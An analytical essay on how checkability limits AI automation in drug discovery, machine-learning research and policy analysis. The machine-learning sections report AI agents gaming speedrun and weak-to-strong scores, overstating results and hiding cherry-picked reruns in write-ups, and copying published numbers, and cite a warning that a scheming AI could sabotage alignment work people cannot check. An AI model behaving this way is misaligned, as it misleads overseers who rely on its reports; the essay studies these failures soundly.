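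Zasocitinib is the candidate closest to approval. Its owner, Takeda, reports that in two phase 3 trials with about 1,800 people, 69 to 71% of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on placebo. In a direct comparison with Sotyktu, an approved drug with the same target, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14% on Sotyktu.

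Whether AI discovered zasocitinib is open to dispute. Nimbus Therapeutics used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a known target. The company's research president told PharmaVoice that he would not call it the "first AI-approved drug". Zasocitinib is therefore good evidence that computers can help design an excellent molecule, but weak evidence that AI can find out what causes a disease.

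Other candidates have failed or been dropped. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists Recursion's REC-994, which showed limited efficacy. Exscientia and its partner Sumitomo dropped DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, after phase 1 even though it appeared safe, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*. As of October 2026, AIAIAI.FYI counted no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval.

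### Good molecules and unproven biology

The most widely cited count of AI-discovered drugs covers 75 that entered human trials from 2015. Few had finished a phase when the researchers counted them at the end of 2023. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports these results:

| Phase | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 | 87.5% | 68–97% |
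| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12–74% |

The phase 1 rate looks high compared with the 40 to 65% that studies usually report for the whole industry, though the FDA's figure of 70% is within the margin of error. The phase 2 rate is about normal, but ten drugs are too few to rule out either a large improvement or a serious problem.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains the difference by what each phase tests. Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, including how the body absorbs it and whether it is safe. Phase 2 also tests whether acting on the chosen target helps against the disease. AI appears to have improved the molecules more than the choice of targets. An explanation less favourable to AI, which *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* attributes to Bender and colleagues, is that most AI programmes chose well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems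 are rarer anyway.

Even if the phase 1 advantage is real, it reduces only the number of phase 1 trials needed per approval. At the review's pass rates, a company needs about 12 drugs in phase 1 for each approval. Raising the phase 1 rate to 87.5% cuts this to about 7. The company still has to run more than six phase 2 trials per approval, because the drugs that reach phase 2 are no more likely to succeed there.

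### The optimists' case

Some AI leaders expect far larger gains. Blekhman cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI will let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. In drug discovery, gains on that scale could come from better targets, faster measures of success, quicker recruitment and more trials at once, each of which would affect a different part of the sequence.

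Better targets would mostly help in phase 2. If AI doubled the pass rate there from 29% to 58%, and later rates stayed the same, each approval would need about three phase 2 trials instead of six. That would save a great deal of money and spare many patients an ineffective treatment, but better targets would not shorten the trials of a successful drug. Evidence that AI can raise the pass rate this way is still missing. Rentosertib's phase 3 result will matter a great deal because nobody had previously linked the drug's target to fibrosis.

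Trials could also finish sooner with better surrogate outcomes, which are measurements that stand in for the benefits patients want. Lung capacity, for example, is already used as a proxy for living longer and breathing comfortably. If AI found a 12-week measurement that could replace the 52-week one, rentosertib's phase 3 trial would take about 28 months instead of 37. But the new measurement would first have to be shown to predict long-term benefit, which takes long trials, ideally of several drugs.

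Insilico has reported that rentosertib lowers patients' "biological age" on six ageing clocks, models that estimate age from biological data. Agreement among the six clocks is weak evidence if they share the same faults, and it doesn't show whether the patients live longer. Regulators also want to know about side effects that appear late. In Takeda's long-term safety study, some patients will take zasocitinib for up to three years, although the skin results took only 16 weeks.

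Faster recruitment would save the most calendar time. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial needs 12 months of treatment per patient, which leaves about 25 months for recruitment and analysis. Halving those 25 months would make the trial 1.5 times as fast. AI could search medical records for suitable patients and choose better sites, but *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* notes that distance from trial sites and lack of trust also keep people away. More precise medicine could make recruitment harder, because trials of a drug for one genetic subtype of a disease can enroll only patients who have that subtype.

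Running more trials at once would increase the number of drugs without speeding up any of them. Insilico nominated nine drugs for development between January and late August 2026. If all nine entered human trials and did as well as the average drug, we would expect fewer than one to win approval. About five million people worldwide have IPF, enough in principle for many more trials, but each trial has to find people who meet its criteria, live near a site and are willing to risk receiving a placebo or an unproven drug.

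If discovery took no time and faster recruitment removed three years of trials, a 12.8-year programme would take 5.3 years, which is 2.4 times as fast. A programme ten times as fast would take 1.3 years, but a 52-week treatment period and a six-month review alone take 1.5 years. Amodei's prediction is about biology as a whole, so it does not require every drug to arrive ten times sooner. But if individual drugs cannot be developed that quickly, the gain has to come from running many more trials at once or from far fewer failures.

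### Drug discovery on the six measures

Designing a molecule and proving that it helps patients are so different to check that they need separate columns:

| Measure | Molecule design | Proof of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Money per check | Computing time, then laboratory work | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Waiting time | Minutes to weeks, months for animals | Years |
| Parallel capacity | Thousands of compounds or more | Limited by patients and trial sites |
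| Error rates | Many false accepts, judged by benefit to patients | Low in large trials, high in small ones |
| Resistance to gaming | Low for scoring models, higher for real cells | High for randomised, blinded trials, lower with weak surrogates |
| Coverage | Binding, absorption and some kinds of harm | Benefit and common side effects, but not rare or late ones |

The forecast is that AI will automate molecule design much earlier than proof of benefit, and results so far are consistent with this. AI systems can already propose molecules that work in cells and appear safe in people, though experts still direct most of the work. If only an approved medicine counts as a result, AI has automated none of the field. Approval of zasocitinib in March would not change that, because people guided its design and ran its trials.

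If checking results is the bottleneck, AI should also automate drug discovery sooner for some diseases than for others. A psoriasis trial can show within 16 weeks whether a drug clears the skin, which is what patients want. A trial in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) takes a year and measures only a surrogate outcome. A drug meant to prevent dementia might need many years of treatment before anyone could tell whether it worked, however quickly AI had designed it.

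## Machine-learning research

Machine-learning researchers test ideas by training and running models, so they don't have to wait for patients or factories. Many of their checks finish within hours and produce a score that a program can read. But a good score on a small model doesn't establish that a method improves the largest models or that a line of research is worth pursuing, and both take much longer to check.

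### From working code to a worthwhile idea

Suppose a researcher has an idea for a better optimizer, the part of a training program that adjusts a model's internal numbers, or parameters. Checking whether the new code runs takes seconds or minutes. This is a weak test of the idea because code can run while implementing the wrong algorithm, as Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI for Auto-Research*.

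The next check is a small training run. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, participants train a language model with 124 million parameters until its validation loss falls to 3.28. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. The evaluation group METR (2026) describes the contest as a small-scale version of pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* reports that two AI agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, using about 14,000 hours of H200 chip time. Each run averaged about 1.4 chip-hours, or about ten minutes on eight chips, and would cost about $4 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour.

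Larger runs quickly become expensive because the computing needed is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. A model 1,000 times as large, trained on 1,000 times as much text, needs about a million times as much computing. At that scale, the $4 run would cost $4 million and occupy 1,000 chips for two months.

Researchers also use checks between these extremes. OpenRSI, a project that builds tests for AI research agents, budgets 18,432 hours on H100 chips for one run of a task that involves testing pretraining methods on increasingly large models. A task on post-training, the further training that makes a pretrained model more useful, takes 20,864 hours. These would cost about $55,000 and $63,000 at the same assumed price. Choosing good training data can cost more. Hugging Face used over 200,000 H100-hours on comparisons and experiments to find its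 best data mixture for models that handle both images and text.

No training run can show whether a research direction was worth pursuing. Conference reviewers give an opinion within months, but they often disagree. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Even when a paper deserves acceptance, it can take years of later work to show whether its idea was useful.

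### How many runs it takes to detect a small gain

Two runs of the same training program usually end with slightly different losses because the program chooses the model's starting parameters at random. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas (2026) trained seven extra models to check whether some apparent improvements were only noise. The starting parameters made a considerable difference, while randomness later in training had little effect.

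Noise in training results can easily hide a real improvement. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reports that the loss in speedrun experiments had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 0.0014. Suppose a new optimizer lowers the average loss by 0.001. If the researcher trains one model with each optimizer, the difference between the two losses has a standard deviation of about 0.002, twice the gain, so the better optimizer would look worse 31% of the time.

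Repeating the runs and comparing averages solves this problem. If the researcher wants a 90% chance of detecting a real gain, and only a 1% chance of accepting an optimizer that makes no difference, the number of runs needed is roughly

runs per optimizer = 2 × 13 × (standard deviation ÷ gain)².

The 13 comes from (2.33 + 1.28)², where 2.33 corresponds to the 1% limit on false accepts and 1.28 to the 90% chance of detection. Detecting a gain of 0.001 therefore takes about 51 runs with each optimizer, or 102 in total. At 1.4 chip-hours per run, these runs cost about $430.

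| Gain in loss | Runs per optimizer, standard deviation 0.0014 | Runs per optimizer, standard deviation 0.0023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.002 | 13 | 34 |
| 0.001 | 51 | 138 |
| 0.0005 | 204 | 551 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. The second column matters because the standard deviation djdumpling measured rose to 0.0023 after one change to the training program, although the rise may also be due to too few runs.

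Using the same seeds for both optimizers can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to compare them. If this removed 80% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in the difference between their losses, the researcher would need about 10 runs per optimizer instead of 51. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that in 42 of about 100 agent runs, the AI agent discovered that repeating a training run with the same seed changed the loss much less than switching seeds did.

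Developers can rarely afford to repeat runs at the largest scale. If each run cost $4 million, the 102 runs would cost more than $400 million, so a developer would have to rely on very few large runs and on trends from smaller models.

### Gains that vanish and scores that agents game

A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. For example, the best amount of text to process before each update depends on the model's size, so a setting tuned on a small model can work poorly for a larger one. Prime Intellect is unsure whether methods from the speedrun would be useful in real model training, though some speedrun improvements have been used in much larger models.

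Researchers test a method at several model sizes to see whether its savings shrink as models grow. If it saves 10% of the computing at 100 million parameters, 5% at a billion and 2% at 10 billion, it will probably save little at 100 billion. But estimating the trend requires a precise measurement at each size, which takes repeated runs.

Calculations made before training can also mislead researchers. In one of djdumpling's experiments, starting with shorter passages of text should have saved about three seconds of training. Each step got faster, but every change of length forced the program to recompile its code, which took more time than the faster steps saved.

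Agents can also improve a score without improving the method. If an agent runs an unchanged speedrun program ten times with different seeds and keeps the best result, that loss will be about 0.002 below the average, which is twice the real gain in the optimizer example. In Prime Intellect's earlier experiments, agents exploited their freedom to choose the number of runs, so the company made them train each proposed record eight times on fixed seeds. The average loss must be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28, a margin that would occur by chance about once in a thousand attempts.

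The rules of another training contest, *record submissions*, require entries to lower the loss by at least 0.005 nats, with enough repeat runs to show the gain at the 1% significance level. They waive the repeat runs for changes that only speed up the program without changing the machine learning, because such changes don't have to be distinguished from noise in the loss.

Even if checks wrongly accepted only one useless method in a thousand, testing 10,000 of them would produce about ten false records. Other forms of gaming don't depend on noise. METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability on software tasks depended heavily on how it treated the cheating it detected. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI acknowledges in its safety documentation that the model sometimes cheats. In a contest to train an image classifier quickly,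 *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable 5 led both in speed and in gaming the task.

### Searching for a better score

Agents do well when experiments are cheap and the goal is to improve a single number. Prime Intellect's larger experiment tested 18 AI models in 153 attempts. Each agent had eight H200 chips, no internet access and a working speedrun program, and had to reach a loss of 3.28 in as few training steps as possible. The starting program needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600.

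Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, which closed 82% of the gap to the human record. Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.6 Sol 36%. Fable 5 took 8.7 days, and had closed about 41% of the gap after the first day. Prime Intellect usually started at least three attempts per model and continued only the most promising one, so a typical attempt would do worse than these figures.

The models mostly found similar ideas, but the stronger ones ran better experiments. They tested borderline ideas on three seeds and ran eight only when the evidence justified it. They also retested rejected ideas after changing other parts of the program. For Fable 5, one late retest saved 31 steps. Eighteen gains of that size would add up to almost all of its improvement. Weaker models rejected ideas after a single run, or because their own code had crashed.

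None of the agents invented a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect also describes a different test, Intology's NanoGPT-Bench, in which agents had about 2.7 days and recovered less than 10% of the progress humans had made in five months. How much agents achieve therefore depends heavily on the model, the time available and the exact task.

### Finding a new method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, a test with a harder task that also had a measurable score. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 chip-hours to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access.

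On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training considerably slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of training time, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seemed to come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The agents overstated both results in their write-ups. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, although their working notes showed they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both agents also exaggerated how new their methods were. An expert would therefore have to check every result before using it, which removes much of the benefit of delegating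 the work.

Newer models had probably seen SDPO during training but still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments, so having the right idea was not enough. InnovationEval has so far used only one human method as its standard, and the percentages could be quite different with another.

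### Answering an open question

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions with no score to optimise. They took the questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when data in a table no longer resembles the data a model was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use and additional chips for experiments. The original authors then graded Claude's papers as conference reviewers would.

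The agents handled all the engineering except one bug in the software that ran them. They fixed rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. But the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents went wrong mostly in choosing experiments. They started with hypotheses that resembled the authors' early ideas, but abandoned them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, none of which worked, and concluded that such signals could not help. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

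The agents also responded poorly to criticism. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents mainly added caveats and narrowed their claims. They never started over with a new approach, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A second test on the table question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced many of the same failures, although Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

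Two questions are a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach, which they had developed over months. They also disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself rapidly. Still, the problems were severe enough that mild bias would probably not have changed the verdicts. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited the model's ability to do this kind of research.

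### Why agents search better than they invent

The agents in InnovationEval had a measurable score and still did badly, so a score alone cannot explain the difference. The speedrun also lets an agent try far more ideas, and small changes to known methods add up. At 1.4 chip-hours per run, InnovationEval's budget of 3,000 chip-hours would allow about 2,100 speedrun experiments. If one post-training experiment took 50 chip-hours, the same budget would allow only 60, and the agent would need better reasons for each one.

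The open questions were harder still, because an agent had to decide which data would be convincing and when a negative result was strong enough to justify abandoning an idea. A wrong decision did not produce an error message or a lower score, so the agents could do a lot of competent engineering on experiments that did not answer the question.

This supports the forecast's claim that AI automates easily checked work first. But as in Greenblatt's machine-learning trial, easy checking wasn't enough when progress needed a new idea. Some failures may also have little to do with checking. An agent that forgets instructions or leaves half its budget unused could improve without any change in how people evaluate its work.

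OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar divide in the company's internal figures. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas they identified for GPT-6 Astra.

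### What other researchers can check

Kong and colleagues cite one AI system that wrote complete papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 in 228 hours. If a weak paper had a 5% chance of passing an unreliable review, 100 such papers at $15 each would cost $1,500 and yield about five acceptances. Reporting only those five would make the system look far better than it was. Kirgis and colleagues therefore regard an occasional acceptance as weak evidence of research ability.

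To judge such results, other researchers need to know how a system obtained them. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems that people could run and found released code for 83% of them. For only 38% did they find the random seeds or execution traces (records of what the system did during a run) that others would need to reproduce a result. They also found a reported method for checking whether results were new for only 38%.

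Code without this information may still help someone test the general method, but it doesn't show whether the reported score was typical or the best of fifty attempts. Of the nine systems that Ding and colleagues classified as completing the full research loop themselves, seven only reran experiments mechanically, and one claimed to do more without outside confirmation. The ninth, the only one whose checks had been validated externally, predated language-model agents. The sample was small and included five systems from neighbouring fields. Two people classifying the systems agreed less often about novelty checks than about released files, so the novelty figure is less certain.

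### How the checks compare

The same field contains checks almost as convenient as a proof assistant and others that depend on years of expert judgement:

| Measure | Code tests | Small training runs | Large training runs | Judging a direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money per check | Close to nothing | A few dollars per run, hundreds for a reliable comparison | Tens of thousands of dollars to millions | Experts' time |
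| Waiting time | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to hours | Days to months | Months for a review, years for the real answer |
| Parallel capacity | Thousands | Thousands with enough chips | Very few at the largest scale | A few specialists per topic |
| Error rates | Wrong algorithms can pass | High for one run, low with many repeats | Small gains are hard to confirm without repeats | Reviewers often disagree |
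| Resistance to gaming | Low if agents can change the tests | Low unless the seeds and rules are fixed | Rerunning is costly, but benchmarks can still be gamed | Persuasive writing can hide weak evidence |
| Coverage | Whether the program works | One score at one size | Performance at the intended size, on the tests chosen | Importance and usefulness |

The forecast is therefore that AI would automate tuning small models and improving training code early, and choosing research directions late. The available results fit this order. METR counted four speedrun records credited to AI agents by April 2026. But a speedrun record is a narrow result, and the method behind it is useful to a developer of large models only if it passes much more expensive tests.

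### Capability research and safety research

Capability research tries to make AI systems more able, while safety research tries to stop them from causing harm. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares how easily people can evaluate the two, using three categories of work. In "number-go-up" work, the main question is whether a clear measurement improved. In "normal science", researchers ask whether an experiment was interesting, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. In "conceptual research", people have to rely mostly on thinking, because neither experiments nor formal methods can settle the question.

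Capability research includes a lot of number-go-up work, such as lowering a loss or raising a benchmark score. It also includes normal science, such as studying why a training method works. Carlsmith places much of alignment research in normal science, but some alignment research is conceptual. Before AI far more capable than people exists to test, researchers may have to judge whether arguments about how it would behave are sound. Carlsmith thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement on questions like these, such as those in philosophy.

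Some safety research has a measurable target. Anthropic had AI agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one. This stands in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers. For example, if the weak teacher gets 60% of answers right and the strong student would get 80% after training on correct answers, a student that reaches 75% with the weak teacher's help has recovered three quarters of the gap.

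*AI Agents Beat Humans on Weak-to-Strong Research*, a summary of the experiment, reports that the agents recovered 97% of the gap in one setting, while people adjusting existing methods recovered 23%. The agents cost $22 an hour each, and they gamed the score in some submissions. Researchers could calculate the score only because they had the correct answers, so nobody can measure the gap this way when people supervise AI on questions they can't answer themselves.

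Anthropic makes a similar distinction in work on automating fixes for alignment failures. An agent can try to improve a model's scores on public benchmarks for deception and for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. However, a model could learn to do well on a deception benchmark and still deceive people in other situations. Research on how to supervise systems that people cannot fully evaluate has no comparable score, and an agent's errors there may go unnoticed.

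Carlsmith is nevertheless fairly optimistic about automating alignment research safely. Capabilities research also includes work that a simple score can't evaluate, so AI companies have a commercial reason to get better at evaluating it. AI could also do a large amount of empirical safety research first, some of which could test ways of evaluating conceptual work. For instance, researchers could train a system to judge arguments they already know to be correct or incorrect, then study how well it judges unfamiliar ones.

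Better evaluation methods might still arrive too late if AI speeds up capability research much sooner. Carlsmith also warns about scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals. A scheming AI could do excellent work where people can check it, and sabotage or withhold the conceptual research that they are least able to judge.

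## Policy analysis

Some of a policy analyst's work is calculation, which a computer can repeat in minutes. The rest depends on what would have happened without the policy, and on how people weigh its gains against its losses. Suppose an analyst advises a state to raise its minimum wage from $12 to $15 an hour, because earlier increases in other states raised pay and cost few jobs. The advice rests on four claims:

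1. The calculation is right. Another analyst can repeat it on the same data in hours or days.
2. The earlier increases caused the changes in pay and employment. Reanalysing old data takes hours, but a new trial takes years.
3. The effect will recur in this state. Checking this takes months or years, because it requires data from other places or times.
4. The policy is worth having. People can debate this and vote on it, but they don't agree on what would prove it.

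The advice is unreliable if any of the first three claims is false, and someone who accepts all three can still reject the policy.

### Repeating the calculation

Researchers often can't get the data they need to repeat a published calculation, which should otherwise be easy. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, sampled 600 papers from 2009 to 2018. The original authors made their data available for only 24% of them. The team tested 143 papers, including some whose data it rebuilt from the original sources, and reproduced 53.6% precisely and 73.5% at least approximately. It got at least approximately the same results for about 88% of papers when it had both data and code, but for only about 38% when it had to rebuild the data.

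Reproduction rates are higher where journals require authors to share their materials. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, examined 110 articles from leading journals with this rule and reproduced more than 85% of the claims.

AI agents can now do much of this work. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the data and code from 54 papers. The better one, Claude Code, got 93.4% of 221 tasks right and completed every task correctly for 78% of the papers. Nearly all the tasks used results that people had already reproduced, so the scores measure the agent's skill rather than the quality of the literature.

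In ten of the tasks, data or code was missing, so the correct answer was that the result could not be reproduced. Claude Code recognised all ten when it had only the data and code. When the researchers also gave it the original paper, its accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3%, because it tended to copy the published number instead of reporting the problem. An agent that checks calculations should therefore not see the answers it is checking.

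Agents can also work without the original code. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents only the data and a description of the methods from each of 48 papers. The three best agents got the direction of the published effects right about 85 to 91% of the time. This is a loose standard, since an agent would pass if it estimated a 5% fall in employment where the paper found 1%. But most of the errors arose because papers described their methods incompletely, which would also have misled a human analyst.

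Finding the original authors' mistakes is harder. In Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues' *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), AI assistance gave researchers no measurable advantage, and teams that used it tended to detect fewer major errors. The best AI reviewer in Litvak's *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) caught 71 of 100 errors planted in psychology papers. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions of information from the paper.

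### Why past data cannot settle the cause

Suppose a state raises its minimum wage during an economic boom, and the share of teenagers with jobs rises from 30% to 32%. The boom may have added two percentage points and the wage increase nothing, or the boom may have added three and the wage increase subtracted one. Both explanations fit the data, and even a complete count of the state's teenagers would not show which is right. The boom is a confounder, something that affects the outcome and tends to occur with the policy. If states are more willing to raise the minimum wage in good times, data from more states will have the same problem.

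A common remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the state with a similar one that did not change its minimum wage. If teenage employment in the second state rose from 30% to 33%, the estimated effect is 2 - 3 = -1 percentage point. The estimate is correct only if employment in the first state would also have risen by three points without the policy. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the analyst has to assume it. As the economist Scott Cunningham (2026) explains in *Claude Code 45*, researchers can measure a difference between groups, but they need assumptions to identify its cause.

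A randomised trial replaces this assumption with a lottery. If a government drew lots to decide which of 200 towns raised their minimum wage, towns with booming economies would end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. Researchers could calculate how large a difference chance alone was likely to produce. But employers might take a year or more to adjust their staffing, and workers commuting between towns could blur the comparison. Governments also rarely set minimum wages this way.

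A natural experiment is an event that divides people into groups much as a lottery would, though nobody planned it as a study. For example, if a law sets a higher minimum wage from the age of 21, researchers can compare workers just below that age with workers just above it, who should otherwise be much alike. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity. Natural experiments avoid the wait for a trial, but researchers can't arrange them to fit the question they want to answer.

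Even with a natural experiment, the result can depend on the analyst's choices. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had AI agents re-estimate the main claims of 324 papers that used 13 natural experiments in finance and accounting. The agents tried many combinations of defensible choices, such as which firms to include and how to define the outcome, with a median of 192 combinations per paper. For claims of an effect in a particular direction, an average of 68% of the estimates had the published direction, but only 25% were also statistically significant at the lenient 10% level. Claims based on regression discontinuities held up better than those based on difference-in-differences.

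Brodeur and colleagues found published results much more robust than Gao and Xiao did. In their 110 articles, 72% of significant estimates stayed significant and kept their direction. Some of the gap may come from the data, since Gao and Xiao could find the authors' data or code for only 20 papers and used substitute data for 77. Some may also come from their agents changing several choices at once. For claims the agents had reproduced, an average of 64% of analyses that changed one choice still supported the claim, compared with 47% of those that changed three or more. A true effect can lose significance in a noisy but defensible analysis, so the 25% is not the share of findings that are true. Surviving every analysis also doesn't prove a causal claim, because all 192 versions could share the same confounder.

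### Analysts who find what they expect

These choices let an analyst's expectations affect the answer, and AI agents have the same weakness. Cunningham gave 300 agents the same data on minimum wages and employment. One group also read a summary of papers that found job losses, another read a summary of papers that found no effect, and a third read neither. The first 150 agents all had to use the same method, and the three groups' estimates had similar distributions.

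The other 150 could choose among three methods. Those that had read about job losses picked an older method with known flaws about 24 percentage points more often than the rest. They also found more negative effects on employment. Cunningham attributes this mainly to their use of longer periods of data and a different measure of the policy, rather than to the method's best-known flaw.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents opposing beliefs about immigration and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. The agents' estimates differed in line with their beliefs, and the gap was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained even after the researchers scrambled the data to remove any real relationship.

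Reviewers had little chance of noticing the bias, because each agent had tried 100 statistical models and they saw only the one it reported. Across this and three other questions, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the analyses. Human experts reviewed 40 of the analyses, and a majority of the experts passed 78% of those. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so a campaign group could commission 100 for $168 and publish the one most useful to its cause.

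Asking AI agents to review each other's work doesn't remove the disagreement either. In Gao and Xiao's *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents tested six hypotheses about the same stock market data. Written reviews by other agents barely changed the spread of estimates. The estimates converged only after the agents saw the five top-rated reports, largely through imitation. A more promising method was to have agents list the defensible analyses of a published paper and run them all, for tens of dollars per paper. Five of the ten papers examined this way included a claim of robustness that their own data did not support.

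### Whether the effect will recur

A correct causal finding about one place may not hold in another. Raising the minimum wage to $15 changes little in a city where almost everyone already earns $20, but it could affect most employers in a town where typical pay is $13. Standard theory predicts that a higher minimum wage reduces employment in a competitive labour market, but an employer that dominates a town may hold wages down and leave jobs unfilled, in which case a higher minimum can increase employment. Cunningham therefore describes a family of minimum-wage effects. He cites a 2015 University of Chicago survey of experts, conducted after decades of research, in which 26% agreed that a gradual increase in the federal minimum wage would reduce employment, 24% disagreed and 38% were uncertain.

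The broadest evidence on whether social science findings replicate comes from Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. They repeated studies from 164 papers, using new data or existing data that the original researchers had not used. They found a significant effect with the original pattern for 49.3% of the papers. The rate for economics was 42.5%, based on only 24 papers. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Some decline was likely, because the team selected only positive findings, which are more likely to be overestimates.

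The success rate also depends on the definition of success, ranging from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 definitions. A study that replicates can still be wrong about the cause, because the new study may share the old one's confounder. If states keep raising their minimum wages during booms, repeated studies could find that employment rises afterwards.

AI forecasts could save time if they predicted trial results accurately, but the evidence so far is limited. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2026) combined choices simulated by a language model with real data from 10% of the regions in a field experiment. It estimated an effect of -0.65 percentage points, close to the full experiment's -0.60. With human data from only the first day, the estimate was -0.24, with a narrow margin of error. If the full experiment is the right standard for that forecast too, the estimate was wrong and its margin of error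 was too narrow. The method also needed real data to correct the simulated choices, so it could make a trial smaller but not replace it.

Forecasts of a policy's effect are harder to check than forecasts of an outcome. If an AI system predicts that teenage employment will be 31% two years after a minimum wage increase, the state can wait and measure it. But if the system predicts that the increase will lower teenage employment by one percentage point, measuring employment isn't enough, because nobody knows what it would have been without the increase. The state needs a comparison group, and so faces all the difficulties of causal inference.

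### Whether the policy is worth having

Suppose everyone agrees that a minimum wage increase would give 100,000 workers an extra $1,000 a year each, and that 3,000 people would lose jobs that pay $20,000 a year. The workers would gain $100 million a year, and those who lose their jobs would lose $60 million. Someone who counts every dollar equally would see a net gain of $40 million, leaving aside employers and customers. Someone who thinks a dollar lost through unemployment matters twice as much would count the loss as $120 million and oppose the increase. No experiment can show which of them has the right weights.

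People also disagree about which outcomes to count. Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors found that minimum-wage increases speed up the adoption of industrial robots (Fortune, 2026). One voter may see this as a threat to jobs and another as a gain in productivity. In Cunningham's experiment, 97% of the first 150 agents chose teenage employment as the outcome, and an analysis of teenage employment would miss the effect on robot adoption.

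Surveys can show how much weight people give to different outcomes, and an election can decide what the government does, but neither shows that a choice is correct. Unlimited time and money would not settle that either. AI can still help by calculating the result under many sets of weights, which would show whether a disagreement about values affects the decision. For example, most of these disagreements would not matter if a policy helped some people and hurt nobody.

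### Policy papers by the thousand

Although these problems are unsolved, the Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich has built a system, Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE), in which AI agents choose a policy question, download public data, analyse it and write a complete paper. According to the lab's *Project APE*, 11 models from seven providers rank ideas, review drafts and audit code, and no model judges its own work. The lab built the system because most of the world's policies are never rigorously evaluated.

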